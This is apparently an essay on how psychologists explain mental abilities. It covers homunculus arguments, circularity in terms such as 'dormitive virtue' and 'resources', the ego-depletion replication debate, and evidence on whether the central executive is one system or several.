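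Fodor defends this story, even though it sounds like a parody. He argues that the list of instructions explains something about how people tie their shoes, and that the little man only stands in for abilities nobody can yet describe. Giving a job to a little man, he writes, "makes explicit our inability to provide an account of the mechanisms". Fodor also uses Ryle's regress in an argument of his own. If people needed separate instructions for speaking Latin and for speaking Latin well, they would need still more for speaking Latin-well well, and so on.

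His defence accounts for the instructions but not for how the little man reads them. He has to find the right volume and understand it, which takes more intelligence than tying a shoe. The foreman and his workers divide up the movements, but the little man still needs just as much intelligence to use the library.

Dennett's version of the strategy, from his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, also covers clever parts like the librarian. He quotes it in *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand English first divides it into subsystems with jobs such as remembering, evaluating and overseeing, then divides each of these homunculi into smaller and "less clever" ones. Eventually the homunculi need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers when told to, and a machine can replace them. Dennett says the programmer has then discharged the homunculi,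 meaning that no part of the theory still needs intelligence.

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, quotes a later version by William Lycan, who replaces the single homunculus with a team whose members are "more specialized and less talented". She finds three requirements in this tradition, known as homuncular functionalism. The parts' abilities must differ from the ability of the whole, they must be simpler than it, and the theorist must keep dividing the parts until their abilities are no longer mental.

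### The largest of eight numbers

Suppose someone can pick out the largest of the numbers 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8, 11 and 6. Saying that a little man in her head picks it out would not explain how she does it. A better account gives the job to seven clerks, each of whom can only take two numbers and pass on the larger.

| Round | Comparisons | Numbers passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 5; 9 and 14; 3 and 8; 11 and 6 | 12, 14, 8, 11 |
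| 2 | 12 and 14; 8 and 11 | 14, 11 |
| 3 | 14 and 11 | 14 |

That makes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. Nobody can guarantee the right answer with fewer, because every number except the largest has to lose at least once and each comparison produces only one loser.

The clerks still need to recognise the larger of two numbers, so the account isn't finished. In binary, 14 is 1110 and 11 is 1011. The first digits from the left match, but in the second place 14 has a 1 and 11 has a 0. The larger number is the one with a 1 in the first place where the digits differ.

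Logic gates can do this. A gate is a small circuit whose output is on or off depending on its inputs. An AND gate is on when all its inputs are on, an OR gate is on when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. Call the digits of one number a1 to a4 and those of the other b1 to b4, from left to right, and let "on" stand for 1. The combination "a1 AND NOT b1" is on only if the first number has a 1 where the second has a 0. Another combination of gates, e1, is on when the two first digits match:

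e1 = (a1 AND b1) OR (NOT a1 AND NOT b1)

With e2 and e3 built in the same way for the next two places, the first number is larger exactly when G is on:

G = (a1 AND NOT b1) OR (e1 AND a2 AND NOT b2) OR (e1 AND e2 AND a3 AND NOT b3) OR (e1 AND e2 AND e3 AND a4 AND NOT b4)

For 14 and 11, the second bracket is on, so G is on. To output the larger number, the circuit computes each output digit as (G AND a) OR (NOT G AND b). This copies the first number when G is on and the second when G is off. If the numbers are equal, it copies the second, which gives the same output as copying the first.

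An AND gate can consist of two switches in a row on one wire, so that current flows only when both are closed. It works without any understanding of numbers. Wires run from the outputs of each round to the inputs of the following one, so nothing has to decide which numbers to compare next. This wiring matters because it is easy to overlook a homunculus that organises the parts.

### A split that leaves one part doing everything

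Someone could also divide the task among a reader who takes in the eight numbers, a judge who picks out the largest, and an announcer who reports it. Although this account has three parts, the judge still has to find the largest of eight numbers, which is the ability the account was meant to explain. The reader and the announcer do only the easy steps before and after.

According to Nizami, Dennett wrote that each box in a flow chart prescribes a function without specifying how to accomplish it, which amounts to "put a little man in there". A psychologist could draw such a chart for the shopper, with an adder, a talker, and a scheduler that decides which of them may proceed. The adder and the talker may be good parts, but the scheduler has the whole job of coordinating them.

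The same doubt applies to research programmes that replace one executive with many control functions. Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver, who favoured this approach, wrote in 2000 that it remained to be seen whether the control homunculus would be "merely fractionated or completely dissolved". If each function must itself understand the situation, the functions are no easier to explain than the single executive they replace.

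### Must the parts be less clever?

Scientists in other fields often explain an ability of the whole by citing a part that has the same ability. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, gives the example of an animal that digests its food because it houses a parasite that can digest it, an explanation nobody calls a fallacy. Sober adds that the idea of clever little men in the head is outrageously false but not empty. If surgeons found some in a man's skull, connected to his eyes and muscles, they would learn a great deal about why he doesn't walk into walls.

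Sober's answer depends on what someone wants to explain. The parasite can explain why this animal digested this meal but not what digestion is, because the parasite's own digestion still needs explaining. Similarly, a clever homunculus might explain why a person sees the page in front of her at this moment but not what seeing is. Psychologists mostly want to explain abilities in general, so they have good reason to avoid clever homunculi.

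His examples also confirm that finding the same ability in a part starts a regress only if the theorist's explanation requires such a part wherever the ability occurs. An animal may contain a parasite that also digests, but no one thinks that an animal can digest only if it contains something that digests, so the parasite needs no parasite of its own.

Figdor goes further and denies that there is any fallacy in giving a part the same ability as the whole. A piano string vibrates in part because its molecules vibrate. Psychologists also explain mental abilities this way. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a mathematical model of how a system learns to predict what will follow. They based it on data from animals but suggested that groups of neurons might fit it too, and twenty years later other researchers used it to simulate actual patterns of neural activity. On Figdor's view,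 an explanation that says both an animal and some of its neurons predict is not circular but incomplete, because someone still has to find out how the neurons do it.

She argues that the lack of a clear standard for recognising an ability makes it mysterious. Rotation is not mysterious in a planet or an atomic nucleus because physicists can use equations to determine when something is rotating. She thinks psychologists are acquiring such equations for mental abilities. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options, such as whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. In the model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. The model captures how people make more mistakes when they try to be quick and slow down when they try to be accurate. Researchers have since used it to study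 decisions in fruit flies.

Figdor is right that repetition does no harm in itself, and the tournament of eight numbers is an example. Each half finds the largest of four numbers, which is the same ability as finding the largest of eight. No regress follows, because the job shrinks from eight numbers to four and then to two, which a few gates can handle. The parts can therefore have the same kind of ability as the whole, as long as their jobs get smaller and the shrinking ends at something a machine can do.

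Figdor has a weaker case for dropping the requirement to discharge homunculi. The drift-diffusion model is illuminating partly because it reduces deciding to adding up evidence and checking the total against a threshold, and simple devices can do both. Her best example therefore does what Dennett asked for. However, it doesn't explain what lowers the threshold when an experimenter tells people to hurry. Theorists who say that the executive "coordinates" usually have no equation for coordinating, so Figdor's argument doesn't support using the word at a lower level.

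### Can part of a brain compare, choose or see?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the strategy for a different reason. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that words such as "see", "decide" and "believe" make sense only when applied to a whole animal. They call saying that a brain or part of a brain decides the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". They follow Aristotle, who wrote that saying the soul is angry is like saying that the soul weaves or builds a house.

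If Bennett and Hacker are right, Dennett's less clever homunculi are no better than clever ones, because it makes no more sense to say that a part decides a small matter than a large one. But they allow exceptions. Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that a researcher escapes the charge by using a word like "decide" in a derived, extended or figurative sense, or as a separate word with the same spelling. Dennett gave a reply of this kind, saying that he ascribes only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of mental abilities to the parts. Figdor objects that this makes his theory impossible to refute, because whenever scientists find memory in a part of the brain, he can say that it isn't real memory.

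The quickest way to settle such a dispute is to remove the mental word and see how much of the explanation is left. "The comparator picks the larger number" can become "the output wires carry whichever input has a 1 at the first place where the two differ", and the second version explains more than the first. Keil retells an old joke about what happens when nothing is left. A dachshund stretches from Boston to New York, and when someone pulls its tail in Boston, it barks in New York. Radio works the same way, but without the dachshund. Similarly, a theorist who says that the brain looks at the retinal image, and then adds that "looks at" is only a metaphor, has withdrawn the explanation without supplying another.

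### Does the division ever reach the bottom?

Nizami rejects the strategy of positing stupider homunculi. He argues that a homunculus by definition has all the abilities of its host, so Attneave and Dennett are merely redefining the term. He adds that one neuron can't sit inside another the way one homunculus sits inside the next.

Neither point is damaging. Attneave and Dennett meant to change the definition, because they wanted to show that theorists could use inner parts without giving them every ability. As for nesting, one function can be part of another without one object being inside another. For example, a circuit that finds the largest of eight numbers includes a circuit that finds the largest of four, but on a chip the components all lie side by side.

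Nizami's other, more serious objection is that even Dennett's simplest homunculi have to answer yes or no, which is making a decision, something whole people do. Joseph Margolis had argued in 1980 that the stupid homunculi never become purely mechanical. Both are wrong about the eight numbers, because an account of the switches leaves no decision to explain. But the example can't show that every mental ability will divide in the same way. Attneave and Dennett showed that a regress can be avoided, but a theory still has to show how to avoid it for each ability.

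Tanney doubts that such work would answer Ryle at all. Fodor had pointed out that a computer doesn't need further rules for following its rules, because its circuits do that automatically. She replies that this only shows how little a computer resembles an intelligent agent. Analysing the metal in a penny, she argues, would explain little about why it can buy things, because that depends on banks and an economy. Whether an action counts as rational may likewise depend on much outside the person's skull.

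That is a good reason not to look for a "rationality module", but a weaker reason not to look for parts that do narrower jobs. When repeating a word aloud slows people who are alternating between addition and subtraction, a psychologist can reasonably ask what the repetition disrupted inside them, whether or not their behaviour counts as rational.

### Dennett's second thoughts

In 2008 Dennett still thought his strategy "basically right" but regretted comparing the mind to a committee. The word suggested a bureaucracy with clear lines of reporting, like the flow charts of early AI. In a computer, every circuit gets the power it needs, and a scheduler allocates processing time. Dennett had come to believe that neurons instead compete for energy, raw materials and influence over other neurons. He wrote that he had stopped the series of homunculi "at least one step too early", because a neuron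 is itself a modest agent with its own needs.

This revision doesn't bring the regress back. Dennett compares neurons to yeast cells and calls them robots, and biologists can explain how a yeast cell takes in food without supposing that it understands anything. But the revision does change what a reader should expect to find. If the parts compete, the outcome may depend on which of them happens to be more active, and there may be no part that chooses between them, though a theorist with an organisation chart in mind will look for one at the top giving orders.

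### How to use the test

After these objections, the test compares the job of the whole ability with the job of each proposed part. A part can be described in mental words and can have the same kind of ability as the whole, as long as its job is smaller. The reader writes down the input and output of the whole and of each part, including whatever connects the parts and decides their order. If any part has the same input and output as the whole, the theorist has explained nothing so far. If every part has a smaller job, the reader repeats the comparison for each of them, until each remaining job is one that a known device or a well-understood biological process could do.

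The explanation of task switching passes the first round of the regress check. Keeping one's place by silently saying "plus, minus, plus" and turning the word "minus" into an act of subtraction are both much smaller jobs than controlling two tasks. Nobody has yet divided the second job far enough to reach something mechanical, so the explanation of this part of the executive is unfinished, but a theorist can say exactly what is missing.

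An executive modelled on a national government fails this check because it has to recognise that something unexpected has happened, judge whether it matters, and choose a response, which is about as much as the whole person has to do. "Monitoring" may pass or fail, depending on what is monitored. A simple circuit could compare the last two letters a person said and signal when they are in alphabetical order, but a monitor that detects whenever an action is going badly would need to understand the action.

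A theory can pass this test and still be false, as Watson's proposal about RNA was. An engineer could replace Fodor's librarian with a scanner, an index and a motor, none of which needs intelligence. The machine might tie shoes well, but the theory would still be false because people have no library in their heads.

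## Check for circularity: is there separate evidence for the part?

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors in a mock medical examination ask a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they applaud and admit him to the profession. Taylor recounts in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* that the phrase has been a byword for failed explanation ever since.

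The answer looks circular. If someone asks the candidate how he knows that opium has this power, he can only point to the sleep that the power is supposed to explain. John Locke made a similar complaint about "faculties" in 1689. He wrote that crediting digestion to a faculty amounts to saying that "digestion is performed by something that is able to digest". Nicolas Malebranche complained that philosophers gave fire as many faculties as it had effects, such as drying, hardening and softening things.

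The candidate could insist that the power is a real thing, distinct from the pattern of people falling asleep. That would remove the circularity, but Taylor points out that the power would then be mysterious, since nobody knows anything about it except that it makes people sleep.

Yet the answer does contain a little information. Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causes, and he imagines a case that the candidate's answer rules out. In this case, opium is inert, but the merchants want to sell it as a sleeping drug, so whenever a customer takes it, they sneak in and administer a drug that works. If opium itself has the power to cause sleep, this story is false. The answer therefore places the cause in the opium rather than in the merchants, the sleepers or the room.

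A chemist who believed that something in opium causes sleep would know to analyse opium. In the early nineteenth century, the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from it. Chemists can detect morphine in a sample without putting anyone to sleep, so they have evidence for the cause that doesn't depend on the effect. Psychologists who believe that "the executive coordinates the two tasks" also know roughly where to look, but they have no sample of the executive to analyse.

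### Summaries and claims about what exists

Some terms need no separate evidence because they only summarize the data. In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) contrast electrical resistance with the electron. To give a wire's resistance is to say how much current a given voltage will produce in it. They call resistance an intervening variable, a convenient summary of measurements. The electron is a hypothetical construct, because physicists who use the word claim the existence of something they have not directly observed.

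A reader can tell an intervening variable from a hypothetical construct by asking whether the term could be wrong even if all the data were correct. Electrical resistance could not be, but a hypothetical construct could. MacCorquodale and Meehl illustrate this with the law that a gas's pressure multiplied by its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. A physicist can derive the law by assuming that gases consist of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics, along with some simplifying assumptions, but the law doesn't prove that the particles exist. That claim is the theory's "surplus meaning", and it needs separate evidence.

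The same term can name either a calculated quantity or a physical change. The psychologist Clark Hull calculated an animal's "habit strength" from four quantities, including how many rewards it had received and how long each was delayed. If the term only names the result of that calculation, anyone who accepts the data and the equation has already accepted habit strength. But if Hull also meant a change in the animal's nervous system, he could be wrong even with an equation that fitted the data perfectly.

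MacCorquodale and Meehl accept both kinds of term but object when writers slide from one to the other without saying so. A psychoanalyst may introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs, then later explain puzzling behaviour by saying that libido flows, is dammed up and turns into anxiety. They object here that these properties were added without notice and are hard to believe in given what biologists know about the nervous system, which has no pipes for libido to flow through. They don't object to libido being unobservable, since that would also count against much of physics.

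Baddeley's reply to Parkin also shifts from treating the central executive as a concept, which would only be a summary, to giving it a limited capacity, which only something that exists can have.

### What would count against it?

Anyone who uses a term to claim that a part exists should be able to name a result that the claim rules out. They should also have some way to detect the part other than through the behaviour it explains.

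Electric current passes the circularity test easily. It deflects a needle, deposits silver from a solution and releases hydrogen from water. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that no definition guarantees that these measures will agree, so their agreement is a discovery. A physicist who says that a current moved the needle can check by weighing the silver, and if no silver has appeared, that counts against the explanation.

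Simple arithmetic shows how much a theory can gain by ruling things out. Suppose an experiment can have outcome A or outcome B. A definite theory gives A a 90 per cent chance. A vague theory fits either outcome equally well, so it gives each 50 per cent. The experimenter runs ten trials and gets nine A's and one B. The probability of that particular series is:

- on the definite theory, 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387
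- on the vague theory, 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098

Dividing one by the other shows that the results favour the definite theory by about 40 to 1. The vague theory is compatible with all ten results, but it would have been just as compatible with nine B's.

The definite theory has this advantage because it made a risky prediction. Each A multiplies the advantage by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Five A's and five B's would have favoured the vague theory by about 165 to 1. The prediction is risky only if the theorist commits to the 90 per cent before seeing the results.

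The ratio compares only these two theories. Another theory that also gave A a 90 per cent chance would do equally well, even if it described a different mechanism. People also have to weigh the ratio against what they had reason to believe beforehand. Someone who initially thought the definite theory a thousand times less likely than the vague one should still think it 25 times less likely.

In *Fake Explanations*, Yudkowsky tells a story about physics students who touch a metal plate next to a hot radiator and find the near side cool and the far side warm. Some suggest air currents or strange metals, and Yudkowsky imagines one stammering something about heat conduction. The instructor had turned the plate around before they came in. Heat conduction would normally make the near side warmer, so a student who also uses it to explain a cooler near side has made a definite theory vague. Yudkowsky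 argues that someone who can explain any outcome equally well has no knowledge.

One reader objected that heat conduction has equations behind it, unlike phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. A physicist who applied those equations would see that a plate left alone could not have settled into this state, and might even work out from a few measurements how long ago someone had turned it. "Heat conduction" is a real explanation only when the person saying it has worked out what it implies, as the physicist has and the student has not. "The executive" can likewise be a real or a fake explanation, depending on whether the psychologist using it has done that work.

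### Resources that explain every result

When people do worse at two tasks because they are doing them together, psychologists often say that the tasks compete for a limited mental resource, like Kahneman's pool of effort. The main evidence that two tasks share a resource is the same interference that the resource is supposed to explain. If the tasks don't interfere, a theorist can say that they draw on different resources, or that there was enough for both. Unless the theorist says in advance which tasks share a resource and how much each one needs, no result counts against the explanation.

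In *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* (1984), Navon argued that many of the effects psychologists credit to limited resources are just as likely without them. His title alludes to the folk tale of a traveller who offers to make soup from a stone, while the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. He also argued that three tests psychologists considered especially informative have severe limitations. All three rely on the prediction that a task's difficulty will matter more or less depending on how much of the resource is available.

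Baddeley and Hitch relied on this kind of pattern when they found that reciting digits slowed people more on hard sentences than on easy ones. If Navon is right, something else could have produced it, so the case for a shared work space is weaker than it looks.

Navon thought psychologists could tolerate some circularity in an intervening variable if it helped them explain and predict a wide range of observations. If resource theory failed to do that, he wrote, it might turn out to be "excess baggage".

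*Imagine No Resources* (2026) makes a similar case with computational models. People do worse as the number of items they must handle grows, and psychologists commonly take this as evidence of limited capacity. The article shows that models with unlimited, limited or fixed capacity can all produce this pattern. If they all predict it equally well, observing it favours none of them.

Load can affect even a system with unlimited capacity. Suppose someone is looking for a target and has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking any other item for it. With two other items, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10 per cent. With eight, it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The person examines each item just as well as before, but has more opportunities to make a mistake.

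The article proposes that attention selects information, amplifies the chosen signal, and scales every signal relative to the others. Unlike "a resource", these are operations that a modeller can write as equations, so other researchers can derive predictions from them.

### Does willpower run out?

The best-known mental resource outside the study of attention is willpower. In the 1990s the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, and in 1998 they introduced the term "ego depletion" for the state that follows heavy use of self-control. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment. One group starts with a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. The other group does an easier version, in which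 the words and colours match. Both groups then do a different task that also requires self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

For years the evidence seemed strong. A 2010 meta-analysis, co-written by Martin Hagger, combined 198 tests from 83 studies. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) gives its result as a medium-sized effect, d = 0.62. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means the average depleted person does worse than about 73 per cent of the comparison group.

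Small studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect, which can inflate the effect a meta-analysis estimates. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, other researchers reanalysed the 2010 data, corrected for this bias, and found no effect meaningfully different from zero. Another meta-analysis that included unpublished studies found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores.

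In 2016 Hagger, Chatzisarantis and many other researchers published a replication they had registered in advance, so nobody could choose the analysis after seeing the data. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, counts 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. The results were consistent with no effect.

Dang objected that the replication had weakened the first task. In Baumeister's version, people crossed out every letter "e" in a text until this became a habit. They then received complicated rules about which e's to cross out, so they had to keep overriding the habit. The text was also hard to read. The 2016 version used the complicated rules without first building the habit. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs also replied that the task might not deplete anyone. Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* reports that Baumeister had recommended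 the task himself, though he said he had never been very keen on it.

*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021) then reported a larger test. Each of 36 laboratories used one of two procedures designed to tax self-control, with 3,531 participants in all. The effect was tiny (d = 0.06) and not statistically significant. The researchers also calculated a ratio like the 40 to 1 above, and found the data four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of about the size they had expected. When they included the participants they had excluded under their rules, d rose to 0.08, which was statistically significant, but the ratio was then about even. Englert and Bertrams concluded that the study was evidence neither for nor against ego depletion.

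Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, argues that most of the failed replications never produced the depleted state and so never tested the theory. This reply is circular if the only sign of depletion is worse performance on the second task. No result could then count against the theory, because every study that finds worse performance supports it, and he can say the other studies failed to deplete anyone.

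Fatigue reports in the 2021 study might provide the separate evidence needed to avoid circularity. The effect seemed to be larger among participants who reported more fatigue. But this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and people who tire easily may do worse on a second task for reasons unrelated to willpower.

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, avoided circularity by specifying the depleting task independently of its effects. They proposed that earlier replications had used tasks that were too mild. Their participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task in which they had to look away from a signal that suddenly appeared, instead of towards it. They then did a second task in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between d = 0.31 and d = 0.35, and the data were more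 than 700 times as likely if the effect existed as if it didn't. The prediction could have failed, so its success counts as evidence for the effect.

The 2025 result is good evidence that long, demanding work impairs self-control afterwards, but weaker evidence that a supply of willpower has run low, because ordinary tiredness or boredom would produce the same result. A comment under Baumeister's essay quotes the psychologist Michael Inzlicht as saying that the new task looks more like the ones researchers use to produce fatigue in the laboratory. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the study supports ego depletion as a summary of what people do after hard work, but the limited supply is still surplus meaning.

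Other researchers had already tried to explain the effect without a limited supply. In 2010 Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported that only people who believed their willpower was limited showed depletion. The evidence for this explanation was also weak. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023) note in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* that the original study had 60 participants, and they call its statistical evidence shaky. In 2021 Vohs and colleagues found no sign that such beliefs made a difference.

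Baumeister has also changed what the supply is supposed to do. He and his colleagues found that depleted people could still perform well if offered a good incentive, which should be impossible if they had no willpower left. He concluded that people conserve their remaining willpower. It was reasonable to revise the theory in response to evidence, but the new version rules out less, because it can explain poor performance as conserving willpower and good performance as spending the reserve. It still implies that people who draw on the reserve will be especially depleted afterwards. Baumeister says that they are, and a preregistered test of that claim would be better evidence about the supposed reserve than another demonstration that people do worse after a tiring task.

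### Can the central executive explain anything at all?

In 1993 the psychologist Alan Allport criticized the central executive for having "practically unconstrained explanatory powers". To his knowledge, the idea had not led to any research that tested specific hypotheses. This was three years before Baddeley published his list of four functions, when a psychologist could credit the executive with almost anything the model's other parts did not explain. Allport also objected that no single place in the brain contains an executive.

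In *The Central Executive System* (2018), Buehler concedes that the executive was little more than a placeholder for several decades, but he thinks later research has removed the basis for Allport's charge. He says psychologists now widely agree on three basic functions: switching between tasks, maintaining relevant information in working memory, and inhibiting habitual responses and distractions. Experimenters study each function with simple tasks, and statistical comparisons of people's scores on these tasks have already counted against one popular claim about inhibition. Typical delays, error rates and capacity limits restrict what anyone can attribute to each function.

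Buehler also denies that the executive duplicates the abilities it helps to explain. On his account, when someone on Hollywood Boulevard adds 123,145 and 224,187 in her head, the executive keeps the numbers and the carried 1s available and stops the neon signs from distracting her, while other parts of her mind do the arithmetic.

This makes the executive's job smaller than the whole person's, but it doesn't yet rule out much, because we can say inhibition failed if the signs distract her and succeeded if they don't. The executive would also have to ignore an advertisement but let a fire alarm through, and "inhibition" doesn't explain how it would tell them apart.

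Another of Buehler's examples is less circular. Someone makes a mistake in a sum while remembering a string of letters and listening to loud music. According to Buehler, remembering the letters uses some of the person's resources for controlling thought, which leaves less for shutting out the music. If so, the music should interfere less when they have no letters to remember, which an experimenter could check. But if the music interfered just as much either way, a theorist could still say that the letters used too little of these resources to matter.

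To close that escape route, the experimenter would need to know how heavily the letters load the executive before testing their effect on the sum. The experimenter could measure how much the letters disrupt an unrelated task, such as producing random numbers, and use the result to predict how much they will increase the harm from the music. Researchers usually say that a task loads the executive because it interferes with other tasks they already attribute to the executive. If measurements from one set of tasks predicted interference in a different set, they would support the executive in a way similar to how the needle and the silver support electric current.

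Allport's criticism no longer applies to every claim about the executive. Baddeley and his colleagues assumed that the executive binds colours and shapes together in memory. This assumption could be tested, and they abandoned it when their counting experiments contradicted it.

But after that failure the model dropped only one of the executive's jobs and kept the executive. An experiment can show that the executive doesn't do a particular job without giving anyone a reason to doubt that it exists. *Striking at the Heart of Cognition* makes a broader version of Allport's complaint, arguing that psychologists conceive of working memory as a whole too broadly for it to explain any particular piece of thinking.

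Buehler compares research on the executive with the science of vision, which progressed by breaking one large problem into smaller ones, though he admits that executive research does not yet have fully successful mathematical models. The comparison supports the smaller functions better than the system they supposedly belong to. A psychologist can study switching, maintenance and inhibition without assuming that they are parts of one executive. That assumption would be worth making if it predicted something that the separate functions don't, for example that heavy use of inhibition will impair switching even when the two tasks have nothing else in common.

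## Check for unity: does the name cover one thing or several?

If a single executive switches between tasks, maintains information and inhibits habits, then keeping it busy with one of these jobs should impair the others, and damage to it should impair them all. People who are good at one job should tend to be good at the rest, and practice on one should carry over to the others. Researchers test these predictions by combining tasks and studying patients, by analysing how people's scores on many tasks correlate, and by training people. All three methods have produced evidence that the name covers more than one thing, but each can mislead.

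### Two tasks at each person's limit

In 1986 Baddeley, Logie and colleagues asked people to remember digits while following a moving target. As Logie describes it, each person first did each task alone. They repeated lists of random digits, which grew longer until the experimenters found the longest list the person could manage. They also kept a stylus on a target moving around a screen, and the experimenters sped up the target until the person could stay on it only about 70 per cent of the time. Then everyone did both tasks at once, using the list length and target speed found for them.

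The individual limits matter because patients and older people often do worse on single tasks. If everyone had faced the same digits and the same speed, a patient might have done badly on the two tasks together only because each was already too hard. The experimenters also chose tasks that don't physically interfere with each other. People heard and spoke the digits, and used their eyes and one hand for the target.

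Healthy adults, young and old, kept about 80 to 85 per cent of their single-task performance on both tasks when they did them together, while people with Alzheimer's disease lost about 40 per cent. If each task alone used up a single supply of attention, the healthy adults should have done far worse when they had to divide it.

The healthy adults' results count against a single supply that limits both tasks, but the tasks may still share something. The number of digits people can repeat may depend mostly on the phonological loop, and their tracking speed mostly on the eye and hand. People could then reach their limit on each task while using little of the executive's capacity. The patients' results suggest that combining tasks adds a demand beyond those of the separate tasks, and that the disease makes this added demand harder to meet.

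### Is combining tasks just harder?

A sceptic could reply that two tasks are harder than one, and that people with brain damage cope worse with anything hard. In *Is There a Specific Executive Capacity for Dual Task Coordination?* (2004), Logie, Cocchini and colleagues tested this explanation in three experiments, each comparing eight patients with eight healthy older people and eight younger ones.

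They measured how much each person's performance on each task fell when they did both at once, as a percentage of single-task performance, and averaged the two losses. For example, if someone's time on target fell from 80 to 60 per cent and their digit recall from 90 to 81 per cent, the losses would be 25 and 10 per cent, and the average 17.5 per cent. In the first experiment, people did both tasks at their own limit and also in a much easier version, with two fewer digits and half the speed.

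| Average loss from combining tasks | Younger | Older | Alzheimer's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks at the person's limit | 2.2% | 7.5% | 17.9% |
| Both tasks much easier | 3.3% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

The patients lost more than the others even when both tasks were easy. In the second experiment, people did one task at a time at five levels of difficulty, some beyond their limit. Between the easiest and the hardest level, time on target fell by 62 percentage points for younger people, 64 for older people and 57 for patients. So difficulty alone didn't hurt the patients more than the others. In the third experiment, people again did both tasks while the experimenters varied the difficulty of one, and the patients' extra loss stayed about the same at every level.

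These results are good evidence against the sceptic, but they don't show that the two tasks are independent. The 2004 analysis found that list length had a statistically significant effect on tracking, of a similar size in all three groups, although Logie wrote in 2016 that longer lists of digits had left tracking unaffected in every group. Faster tracking had no such effect on digit recall. The older people's loss of 7.5 per cent did not differ significantly from the younger people's 2.2 per cent, but with eight people in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference.

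Nearly all of the patients' extra loss was in tracking. Logie and colleagues suggest that patients protected their digit recall because the experimenter could hear every mistake, while only a computer recorded the tracking. If so, the patients could still decide which task mattered more, which is one of the functions theorists assign to the executive.

Kaschel, Logie and colleagues found the deficit in Alzheimer's patients but not in people with chronic depression, even when the two groups had equally poor memory for events (*Alzheimer's disease, but not ageing or depression, affects dual-tasking*). But the deficit may not appear at the very start of the disease. In a study using a pencil-and-paper version of the test, neither the 10 people with very early Alzheimer's nor the 33 with mild cognitive impairment did worse than healthy people.

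### What a patient has lost

A patient who fails one task but manages another shows a dissociation. The failed task may just be harder. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes this explanation much less likely, because a task can't be both harder and easier than the other. Together, the two patients show a double dissociation.

Some patients fail the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, but can solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Others show the reverse. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) cites these patients as evidence that executive functions may not be completely unitary. It also describes a problem called task impurity. People can exercise control only over some other activity, such as recognising shapes or planning moves in space,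 so every test of control also measures that activity. A patient who fails the Tower of Hanoi may therefore have intact control but poor spatial reasoning.

Even a deficit in combining tasks needn't mean that a coordinator has broken. Early Alzheimer's disease damages white matter, the fibres that connect distant areas of the brain. Logie suggests that remembering digits and tracking a target use separate networks, and that in these patients each network may still work while communication between the two suffers. In support, he notes that the patients do much worse at remembering which colour went with which shape than at remembering colours or shapes alone, whereas healthy older people show no such extra difficulty. Poor connections would explain both deficits, whether or not a healthy brain contains a coordinator.

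### Overlap in the brain

If there is no coordinator, something else must explain why some pairs of tasks interfere and others don't. In 2014 Menno Nijboer and colleagues scanned people's brains during three tasks: following a target, counting tones, and the n-back task, in which people see a series of items and decide whether each matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. People did each task alone and in all three pairs.

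Nijboer (2016), in *Concurrent multitasking*, reports that tracking and tone counting hardly interfered with each other, while tracking and the n-back task clearly did. The more similar the brain activity for two tasks done separately, the more performance fell when people combined them. The researchers found no brain area that specialised in multitasking.

Other researchers had reported finding a brain area that coordinates tasks, usually because some part of the brain was more active when people did two tasks at once than its activity during each task alone would predict. Nijboer explains that combining tasks can create work that neither involves alone, such as looking back and forth between two parts of a screen. The extra activity might come from eye movements rather than from a coordinator.

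This study is better evidence for the importance of overlap than for the absence of a coordinator. It had only three pairs of tasks, and a coordinator that was also active during single tasks might not stand out in a scan. Two tasks can also activate the same area while using different cells in it.

The amount of overlap can't be the whole explanation either. People find it harder to speak in response to pictures while pressing keys in response to sounds than to speak in response to sounds while pressing keys in response to pictures, even though both combinations use the eyes, ears, voice and hands. *Network Neuroscience of Human Multitasking*, a 2025 preprint, discusses the proposal that the two tasks' representations overlap and interfere, an effect known as crosstalk. It describes the neural basis of multitasking costs as still debated.

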